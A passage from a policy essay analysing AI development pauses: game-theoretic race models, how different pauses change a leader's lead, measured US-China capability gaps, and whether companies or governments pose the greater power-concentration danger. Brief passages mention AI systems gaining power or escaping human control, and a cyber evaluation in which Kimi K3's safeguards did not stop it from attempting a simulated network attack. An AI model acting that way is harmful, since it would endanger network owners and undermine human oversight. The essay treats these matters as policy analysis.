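Now suppose one state is well ahead, with an 88 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice. Racing while the other paused would raise the laggard's chance from 12 to 38 per cent but the frontrunner's only from 88 to 97, so the laggard is much more tempted to race. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the laggard would match a pause only if C were above about 3.6. The frontrunner would match a pause at any C, and would pause even against a racing laggard if C were above about 1.4. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion.

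The laggard has little to gain from the pause in the model, because the pause keeps the odds at 88 to 12 and the laggard would be promising to stay behind. A deal that gave each state an equal chance of winning safely, if inspectors could enforce it, would better fit the common view that whoever is losing wants a deal most. If C were 1, this deal would raise the laggard's payoff from about −0.05 in a race to 0.5 and lower the frontrunner's from 0.6 to 0.5. The laggard would accept it at any C, but the frontrunner would accept it only if C were above about 1.7.

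A state that is falling behind in AI has more reason to want an enforced tie, which the deal in *AI 2040* offers China, but also more reason to cheat if nobody enforces the deal. If the gap is growing, the trailing state will want to sign soon, before its bargaining position gets worse, while the leader may prefer to wait.

Aschenbrenner wants the leader to wait until its rival has no hope of winning before offering a deal. He cites nuclear weapons as a precedent, but their early history is discouraging. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy while keeping its own bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union refused and tested a bomb three years later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when both countries had large arsenals and wanted to stop others from getting nuclear weapons. A rival with no hope of winning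 might also attack the leader's data centres, and Aschenbrenner expects the incentives to strike first to be tremendous.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, present a later model in which two firms share the risk of a disaster and can adjust their speed at any time. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The pattern is similar in that the firms race when the danger is low, hold back when it is high, and could do either in between. When they hold back, the leader stops at a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle and waits, while the follower races until it catches up. The leader gives up some or all of its lead, which people who want democracies to stay ahead would find hard to accept.

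### Doubt about who is ahead

Uncertainty about which state is ahead can make a deal easier to reach. Suppose the two unequal states knew that one of them had an 88 per cent chance of winning, but not which one. Each would have an even chance if both paused, and on average a 67 per cent chance if it raced alone. A joint pause would then be stable if C were above about 0.7, instead of 3.6. Roussel and colleagues expect such uncertainty to help in general, following a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

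But the governments would have to admit that they didn't know. If each was confident that it had the 88 per cent chance, both would refuse an equal deal unless C was above 1.7. Generals and company executives who want more money may encourage either kind of mistake, by boasting about their own programme or exaggerating the rival's.

Secrecy makes a deal harder to keep once it is in force. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a product. A longer delay before release lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. AI developers already use new models internally before releasing them, so each government would want inspectors inside the other's laboratories.

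Those inspectors would also find out which side was ahead. If they arrived before the governments had agreed on terms, that side might lose interest in an equal deal. Negotiators would therefore do better to settle the terms before opening the laboratories, though neither side could then be sure what it was giving up.

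## What different pauses do to the leader's advantage

People who argue about pausing often have different pauses in mind. A six-month pause could cut the leader's advantage to a quarter of its size, leave it unchanged or nearly double it, depending on who stops.

### Four versions of a six-month pause

Suppose one developer is eight months ahead of its nearest rival, and both normally progress at the same rate. The table shows the lead after a six-month pause, in months of progress and in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many tests of AI models. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a month of progress is worth slightly more than one point.

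| Who stops | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Lead afterwards | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (general freeze) | None | None | 8 months | 9.3 |
| Only the leader, because of a limit at its level (frontier-only cap) | None | 6 months | 2 months | 2.3 |
| Only the leader, by choice (unilateral pause) | None | 6 months | 2 months | 2.3 |
| Everyone except the leader, which cheats | 6 months | None | 14 months | 16.3 |

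The cap and the unilateral pause have the same effect here only because they last six months, which is less than the leader's eight-month lead. If they lasted a year, the follower would catch up after eight months. It would then have to stop under the cap, but under the unilateral pause it could keep going and finish four months ahead.

### How each result could fail

A freeze preserves the lead only if it stops everything that affects it. A ban on large training runs would still allow small experiments, and the leader can probably run more of them. If the leader saved up four months' worth of ideas while the follower saved up two, an eight-month lead would grow to ten months soon after training resumed. The starting date matters too. A developer that finished a big training run the week before the freeze would have a new model to sell throughout, while a rival that was a week slower would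 have to sell its old one.

The result for the frontier-only cap assumes that the leader makes no progress. If the rule limits compute rather than capability, the leader can keep improving by using the permitted compute more efficiently. At half its old pace, it would make three months' worth of progress, so its lead would shrink only to five months.

The follower also has to keep its pace, which isn't certain. Followers know roughly what to build because someone has already built it, and some learn directly from the leader's models through distillation. A cap wouldn't take those models away, so a follower could keep copying them until it reached the limit. But a leader with nothing new to sell would have more reason to restrict access to its existing models. If the follower slowed to two-thirds of its old pace, it would still be four months behind at the end.

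If only the leader pauses, the follower might speed up, because investors and researchers may leave a company that has stopped for one that hasn't. A follower that went a third faster would close an eight-month gap in six months. The nearest rival may also be much less than eight months behind. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was less than one point ahead of OpenAI's best model, a lead of about three weeks and well within the margin of error. If Anthropic had stopped alone that summer, OpenAI would probably have taken the lead long before any Chinese developer caught up.

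The last row assumes the leader can cheat at full speed. Hiding a project probably slows it down, and at half speed the lead would grow to 11 months instead of 14. But if AI had already made research ten times faster, six months of secret work would add five years' worth of progress at the old pace. If only the follower cheated, the lead would fall to two months, as it would under a cap.

In the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten summarised, David Manheim argued that most imperfect treaties do some good even though they don't achieve everything their authors wanted. He mentioned arms limits and the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. His argument is reasonable if a pause is meant to slow dangerous work overall, but weaker if it is meant to spread power, because a treaty that everyone except the leader keeps would be worse than no treaty.

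### The jump at the end

An overhang complicates all four cases. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher in the same debate, argued that a pause would probably end in a sudden jump in capability. Most proposals at the time limited training but not chip development, which is politically harder to stop because chips have many other uses. Belrose noted that, at the rate chips were improving, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computation after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years.

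When the pause ended, developers could use all that hardware at once. One or a few AI systems might then become far more capable than the rest and gain immense power. Belrose meant power held by the AI systems themselves, but if the systems obeyed their owners, the owners would hold it.

Belrose also doubted that governments would lift a pause gradually. Countries outside the pause would be catching up, so pressure to end it would grow, and the decision could become a political fight with little to do with safety. Even a gradual end would only partly help, because developers would still be adding computing power faster than they could have without a pause.

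Supporters of a pause also fear a fast jump. Belrose thought almost all the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals came from sudden jumps, because people wouldn't have time to notice a fault and correct it. Leading figures at MIRI, which wants a very long pause, say much the same. But Belrose expected gradual progress if nobody intervened, since each improvement takes much more computation than the last, and thought a pause would create a danger that was otherwise unlikely. People who expect an intelligence explosion think a sudden jump will happen even without a pause.

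The evidence since then is mixed. Epoch AI finds that frontier AI capabilities have risen in a fairly straight line since September 2024, which fits Belrose's expectation of gradual progress. But the rise is more than twice as fast as with the previous kind of model, which gained about six points a year. AI also does far more of AI research than it did in 2023, so "gradual by default" is harder to assume now.

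By Belrose's own figures, the overhang from a six-month pause looks small. Chips would offer only about 15 per cent more computation per dollar by the end, so companies' purchases would matter more. If training compute kept growing 4.5 times a year, the rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, the leading developers would have about twice as much after six months. That could cause a noticeable jump, but only to roughly where they would have been without a pause. After a ten-year pause, the jump could be enormous.

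Another reply is to pause late. Belrose complained that safety researchers would stagnate during a pause because they could only study old models. Astral Codex Ten's surgical pause would avoid much of this problem, since researchers could study the most advanced models, and it would leave little time for an overhang to build up. A leading company could pause alone, because it would use up only its own lead, and OpenAI had promised something of the kind. But a company with a three-week lead could pause for only three weeks before it fell behind. A surgical pause long enough to be useful would therefore require the leading companies to pause together and use up their joint lead over everyone else.

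Who gets the jump matters more for the distribution of power than how big it is. In the worked example, the frontier-only cap left the follower two months behind. Suppose the leader had spent the six months of the cap buying chips and testing ideas on a small scale. If it could use all of this as soon as the cap ended, it would gain six months of progress almost at once and be eight months ahead again. If it had saved up only half as much, it would gain three months and be five months ahead.

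A freeze could end worse, even if everyone obeyed the rules. Both developers would have stored up progress, but if the leader got its new data centres running first, it would be 14 months ahead, the same lead cheating would have given it, until the follower got its own running.

The best answer to Belrose is therefore to control how the pause ends. Governments could cap the leader's chip purchases during the pause, then raise the cap in steps so that followers had time to reach each new level. *AI 2040* would raise its ceiling slowly for much the same reason, though it lets companies keep building data centres. These measures require governments to control hardware as well as training, so people who fear governments would have more to object to.

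### How big the leads are now

The eight months in the worked example is realistic, but estimates vary a lot. Epoch AI compares models on its index. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) each run their own tests. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) describes UK AISI's findings. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a more recent estimate for cyber capabilities, which include finding and exploiting flaws in software.

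| Measured by | Who is behind whom | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models behind American ones | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open models behind closed ones | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, behind leading American ones | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, according to Clark | Open models behind closed ones in cyber capabilities | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
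| Epoch AI | Open models behind closed ones in cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Some of this variation comes from how the gap is measured. For its four-month figure, Epoch AI counted an open model as level with an older closed one if their test scores weren't clearly different. If the open model had to score higher, the gap would be six months. The open and closed models were also eight points apart on average, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

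These uncertainties are nearly as large as the changes in the worked example. A leader that planned to use up its lead on a pause would have to decide whether that lead was four months or eight. If it guessed eight and the lead was only four, it would end up behind.

### Kimi K3

How far China appears to trail America in AI depends heavily on the test, as Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows. In May, Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. About ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot released K3, which rivalled the best American models on important tests. It ranked first in front-end coding, building the parts of websites that people see. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of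 the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up.

On Epoch AI's index, K3 scored 157.3 and Claude Fable 5, which came out five weeks earlier, scored 162.5. American models had passed K3's score between early February and early March, so K3 was about four and a half to five months behind when it came out in July. Epoch AI's margin of error for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which would put K3 about three to seven months behind the trend.

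In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found a gap of only five to seven weeks on a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. That index gives more weight to short coding problems and to agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Moonshot's own list of 35 tests had no cyber tests and hardly any difficult mathematics. The Decoder reported that K3 got about 39 per cent on the hardest level of the FrontierMath mathematics test, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic got close to 90.

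K3 also did much worse than the best American models at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses. The best American models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their own choosing, in about half the cases, while K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It still completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

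The hacking result matters more than the website result to someone worried about concentrated power, because a country could catch up in most commercial uses of AI and still be well behind in the abilities that might help someone seize power.

Percentages can also make a gap look smaller than it is. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. K3 scored about 3 per cent below Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, but that difference represented four or five months of progress. The index has no natural zero, so a percentage difference on it means very little.

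K3 doesn't seem to have broken the earlier pattern. Its preliminary score was exactly on the Chinese trend line, according to Zvi's *On Kimi K3*. In July, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year, almost the same as the frontier. At that pace, Moonshot would have needed about four and a half months to reach Fable 5's score, so a six-month frontier-only cap in July would have been just long enough for it to catch up.

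However, Moonshot set that pace while American companies were releasing better models that it could learn from. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so far behind at hacking. If so, a follower could use a cap to catch up in the skills the leader sells, but still be well behind in the skills the leader withholds.

The gap may have grown since the summer. According to an essay in ChinaTalk, K3 was a full generation behind Fable 5, and the release of GPT-6 might leave it further behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, problems with Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. A six-month cap would still leave three months of a nine-month gap.

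### Models that the public can't use

All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI gives two reasons the true gap between open and closed models may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Leading companies also sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons.

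Anthropic's staff may have had AI about as good as Fable 5 three and a half months before the public did. Employees had access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, Anthropic gave it a restricted launch on 7 April, and the public got Fable 5 on 9 June. By scaling01's estimate, Mythos Preview would have scored about 161 on Epoch AI's index, close to Fable 5's score. The comparison is uncertain because the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic launched, and scaling01 had to convert the score from Anthropic's own index.

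In some fields the difference may have been greater. According to the newsletter TheWhiteBox, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities. The people with access to it therefore had hacking abilities that, on that trend, would not have existed until autumn.

If American companies were again three and a half months ahead of their public models when K3 came out, the real gap was about eight or nine months instead of five. Moonshot presumably also used K3 before releasing it, so the gap would be somewhat smaller. But scaling01 thinks the index understates the gap because it doesn't count how many copies of a model each country can run, or how fast. American companies also spend longer on safety testing, which might hide another month of their lead.

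A pause on training would not remove this hidden advantage. Suppose the leader's public model is eight months ahead of the follower's, and its unreleased model is three months ahead of that. A frontier-only cap at the level of the public model would let the follower get within two months of that model, but the leader's staff would still have a model five months ahead of the follower's. However long the cap lasted, the follower could not close the last three months. The leader could also use the unreleased model to prepare for the day the cap ended.

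### How to tell catch-up from entrenchment

During a pause, observers would have to measure the lead by capability instead of calendar time. A follower that began a six-month freeze eight months behind would end it with what the leader had 14 months earlier. The lead could seem to have nearly doubled when it hadn't changed. On a fixed scale such as Epoch AI's, the gap would stay at about nine points.

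Under a frontier-only cap, the best evidence of catch-up would be followers continuing to improve after the leader stopped. A follower that kept its old pace would gain about seven points in six months, while one that had depended on the leader's new models might gain very little. A gain between the two would be hard to interpret because the margin of error for a single model is about two and a half points either way. Results from several followers would be clearer than results from one, and private tests would be better than public ones that developers can prepare for.

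Inspectors would also need to test the leader's unreleased models at the beginning and end of the pause. If they tested only public models, a company could appear to make no progress while its private lead grew.

A pause could narrow the gap in capability while strengthening the leader's position. Suppose the lead fell from eight months to two, but the leader's share of the world's AI chips rose from 20 to 40 per cent. The leader might well pull ahead again as soon as the rules allowed. Observers should record who bought chips during the pause, and measure the lead again six months and a year after it ended. If the lead was still two months after a year, that would be good evidence that the follower had closed most of the gap. If the lead had returned to eight months, the pause would only have delayed the leader.

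Whether a freeze had entrenched the leader would depend on what would have happened without a pause, which even good measurements wouldn't show. Both sides would need to publish forecasts of the lead before the pause began, because afterwards each could claim to have predicted the outcome.

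## Whether companies or governments are the greater danger

Narrowing the leader's advantage may require a government strong enough to enforce a pause. Two people can therefore agree about what a pause would do to the lead and still disagree about whether to have one, because one mainly fears the companies and the other mainly fears the government. (Rule by a rival state is a separate worry. The government here is the one that people already live under.)

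### Two observers

Suppose two observers, A and B, think a takeover by an AI company or another small group would be exactly as bad as serious abuse of power by the state. They also agree about how likely AI is to escape human control, and both think a slowdown wouldn't change that. They disagree only about how likely each abuse of power is. The numbers are invented, and the two events exclude each other, so each total is the sum of their probabilities.

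| | A, no slowdown | A, slowdown | B, no slowdown | B, slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a company or small group | 10% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Serious abuse by the state | 3% | 5% | 3% | 9% |
| Total | 13% | 9% | 7% | 12% |

A favours the slowdown and B opposes it, though both think that without one, a takeover by a company or small group is more likely than abuse by the state. They disagree because A expects a slowdown to prevent a lot of company power and add a little state power, while B expects it to prevent a little company power and add a lot of state power. So whether someone fears companies or governments more doesn't determine which policy they should support.

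A and B might still agree on a particular slowdown. B would accept one that kept the chance of state abuse below 4 per cent, perhaps by being short and ending the enforcement powers when it ended. A would reject one that raised that chance above 9 per cent. B would also accept a slowdown that reduced the chance of an equally bad loss of control over AI by more than five percentage points.

The result also depends on how long each harm lasts. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count a loss of human influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore it. Their test is for influence lost to AI, but it also works for power held by people. If one kind of rule is harder to reverse and lasts four times as long, it does roughly four times as much harm. The next table weights the same probabilities by how long each harm would last.

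| | A, no slowdown | A, slowdown | B, no slowdown | B, slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally bad | 13 | 9 | 7 | 12 |
| State abuse four times as bad | 22 | 24 | 16 | 39 |
| Takeover four times as bad | 43 | 21 | 19 | 21 |
| Takeover ten times as bad | 103 | 45 | 43 | 39 |

A turns against the slowdown if state abuse is more than three times as bad as a takeover, while B comes to support it if a takeover is more than six times as bad as state abuse. A permanent dictatorship could be far more than six times as bad as a decade of misrule, so beliefs about whether each outcome can be reversed may matter more than the probabilities.

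### What 272 experts thought

Nobody can measure such probabilities, but for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries for something similar. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

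The experts considered 24 risks over the next five years. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

Power centralisation came fourth, with an average severity of 3.47 out of 5. Dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, and weapons and cyberattacks all scored 3.49, so the order of these four means very little. When the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation. Only "weapons and cyberattacks" was chosen more often, at 26.8 per cent.

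The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation at 18 per cent if companies and governments carried on as usual, and at 11 per cent if they took practical, affordable precautions. They expected the same precautions to help more with competition between developers or states, lowering the chance of catastrophic harm from about 17 to 7 per cent. One expert wrote that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes the process hard to reverse by technical means alone.

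These figures can't settle the dispute between A and B. The category covered power held by any "entities or groups", which combined companies with governments, and included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Neither scenario specified a slowdown. The 18 per cent isn't the chance of a takeover, since a large enough financial loss would also count. Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be unusually worried about them.

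The experts also gave most of the responsibility for dealing with AI risks to general-purpose AI developers, governments and regulators, which are the organisations that A and B fear.

### How a company differs from a government

Abuse by a government is much easier to begin than abuse by a company, and it has been common throughout history. A government already has an army, police and prisons. A company would have to acquire the means to use force, perhaps in one of the ways that the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups describes, without alerting a government that could arrest its executives.

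Companies rarely seize political power, but the East India Company conquered much of India with a private army. The British government had the authority to remove it from power but did so only in 1858, a century after the company's decisive victory at Plassey. Investors and officials in Britain had benefited from the company's rule, and the people who suffered most under it could not vote in Britain.

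In a democracy, the government answers to voters, courts and a legislature. The American constitution limits what officials may do to people but mostly doesn't bind private companies, which answer to shareholders, customers and regulators. Other shareholders have little control over a chief executive who holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. But a customer can leave a company far more easily than a citizen can leave a country.

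*Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of notes with an online discussion, divides the existing checks on power into three kinds. Formal checks include laws and elections. Checks on hard power exist because many people have money, weapons and the ability to earn a living. Soft checks include access to information and the advantage that truth often has over lies. Losing one kind makes the others easier to lose. A government that wanted more power would probably start by weakening the courts or elections, while a company that supplied most people's AI assistants might start by influencing what they read.

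Company and government leaders also depend on other people. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he came back. He returned within five days. The staff used their power to protect Altman, but they could have used it against him. They would have had much less power if AI had already been doing their work.

AI could make governments less dependent on their people too, as Kokotajlo warns. One participant in the online discussion was less worried, because Norway stayed democratic after it became rich from oil. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and Norway still needs its people's labour.

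A government can fine a company, break it up, nationalise it or close it down, and no company can do the same to a government. Voters can remove a government, sometimes even after serious abuse. Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties in India in 1975 and jailed her opponents, then called an election in 1977 because she needed some sign of public consent. She misjudged how much she had and lost. A ruler with an automated army might not need that consent, and so might not risk an election.

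A company that seized a country would become its government without having won an election. It would presumably have disabled the courts and the army in the process, whereas an elected government that abuses its power often leaves some institutions working. This is a good reason to think a company takeover would be harder to reverse, but also less likely. The argument is weaker if the state has already automated its police and army, because then neither kind of ruler would need much cooperation from people.

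The two dangers can also overlap. A president could rule with the help of a company's AI, or a company's executives could govern through officials who rely on its systems. A and B's calculations are simpler than the real choice because they treat the two dangers as mutually exclusive.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the US government and Anthropic, a leading AI company, tried to limit each other's power in court. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 that prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what happened next, based on the court's opinion.

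In January, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Amodei three days to accept that wording, and Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

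The department relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the judge found that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The firm says the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

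The two rulings reach opposite conclusions. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), both can stand because they have different legal bases. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

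The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. In three major cases since 2018, that court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

So far, neither side has been able to control the other. The government couldn't make Anthropic accept its terms, but it could stop using Claude and bar contractors from using it for Pentagon work. It could do that because it had other suppliers. A military that depended on a single model would be in a much weaker position. The label hasn't ruined Anthropic. In late September, its leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

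In this dispute, A could object that unelected executives tried to decide how an elected government's army may use their company's tools, while B could object that officials punished a company for refusing to allow mass surveillance. A company's refusal protects the public only if its competitors refuse too, and punishing one company gives the others a reason to comply.

For B, the case also supports Ngo's warning about giving a president control over which companies get chips. A's best reply is that Anthropic could challenge the government in court, and won once, while someone who dislikes Anthropic's rules for Claude usually has nowhere to appeal.

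### The White House Accord

The same administration has been much gentler about safety. On 29 September, four days after the appeals court's ruling, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of supervision. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all three and make sure the problems get fixed. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.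 Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start".

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They only "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

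An outside auditor is better than none, but each company hires its own, and the auditor reports to that company's board. The government has not agreed on a penalty for a company that misses a deadline. The controls Mascellino describes also mainly address what models might do, rather than what a company's leaders might do with them. An auditor could approve all of them without asking who in the company can give a model secret instructions.

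Companies have also weakened rules meant to constrain them. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, a draft executive order in May would have given the government 90 days to review powerful models before release. Trump delayed signing it after the industry objected, and the order he signed in June allows 30 days.

The administration therefore had strong powers over an AI company and used them to get fewer restrictions on military use, while it left safety largely to the companies. A government's power over companies doesn't automatically give the public any control over AI. This is a problem for A, who expects a slowdown to make companies answer to someone. It doesn't fully support B either, because leaving safety largely to the companies lets them keep much of the power that A fears.

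### Whether preventing dangerous AI requires concentrated authority

Some people think the choice between A's fear and B's is partly an illusion, because somebody has to hold a lot of power whatever happens. If advanced AI lets small groups design weapons that nobody can defend against, someone has to stop that AI from spreading. Better defences would have to work against every such weapon and be in place before anyone used one. Deterrence has worked among a few nuclear states but would probably fail among thousands of groups, some of which would want to use their weapons. Controlling the weapons' ingredients could mean watching every laboratory.

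The remaining option is enforcement, which would need to expand as training got cheaper, as Barnett argued about pauses. On this view, the enforcers would also need the most powerful AI, or someone with a better system could defy them. People who accept this argument would rather give the public more control over a few powerful systems than let everyone have one.

The argument is persuasive that some authority is needed if such weapons are possible, but less persuasive that one authority must both enforce the rules and own the best AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites without having any bombs, though it depends on armed states to act when a country ignores its inspectors. The powers to grant permission and to inspect are easier to divide among institutions than the power to use force.

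Dividing authority has drawbacks as well as benefits. Suppose that three bodies fail independently, that each has a 10 per cent chance of falling under corrupt control, and that an honest body has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly blocking something necessary. These figures are also invented.

| Who must agree | Chance that corrupt officials can abuse the power | Chance that honest officials take a necessary action |
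|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 10% | 90% |
| All three bodies | 0.1% | 73% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 97% |

Requiring any two of the three bodies to agree leads to less abuse and fewer missed emergencies than a single authority. Requiring all three to agree almost eliminates abuse, but the bodies would fail to act in more than a quarter of real emergencies. If one missed emergency could kill millions of people, that is a serious argument for choosing a single authority over requiring all three to agree.

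This result depends heavily on the three bodies being independent. If one president appointed all their leaders, the same corruption could affect all three, and the chance of abuse might return to 10 per cent. The bodies would need different backers, such as a legislature, a court and a foreign government. They would also need time to consult, which an emergency might not allow. One solution is to let any single body halt a project for a few days but require two to extend the halt. A body could use even a short halt to harm a disfavoured company, so it should have to give reasons that a court can review.

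The same approach could apply to the AI systems themselves. Legislators could vote on what a government's most powerful systems may do, and any order to use force could require approval from several officials. Developers could also train models to obey the law even when their operators tell them to break it. Such rules would restrain a company's chief executive as well as a president, so they should appeal to both A and B.

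Some people are less worried about who ends up in charge. One participant in the discussion of *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* suggested that AI could create so much wealth that even slightly generous rulers would provide for everyone, since it would cost them almost nothing. Another answered that power over people who can't fight back usually makes rulers callous. Even generous rulers could change their minds or leave power to someone worse, and the people who depended on them could do nothing about it.

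Dividing authority might not be enough to persuade B. If it halved the 9 per cent chance of state abuse that B expects under a slowdown, B's total would fall from 12 to 7.5 per cent, still slightly above the 7 per cent B expects without one.
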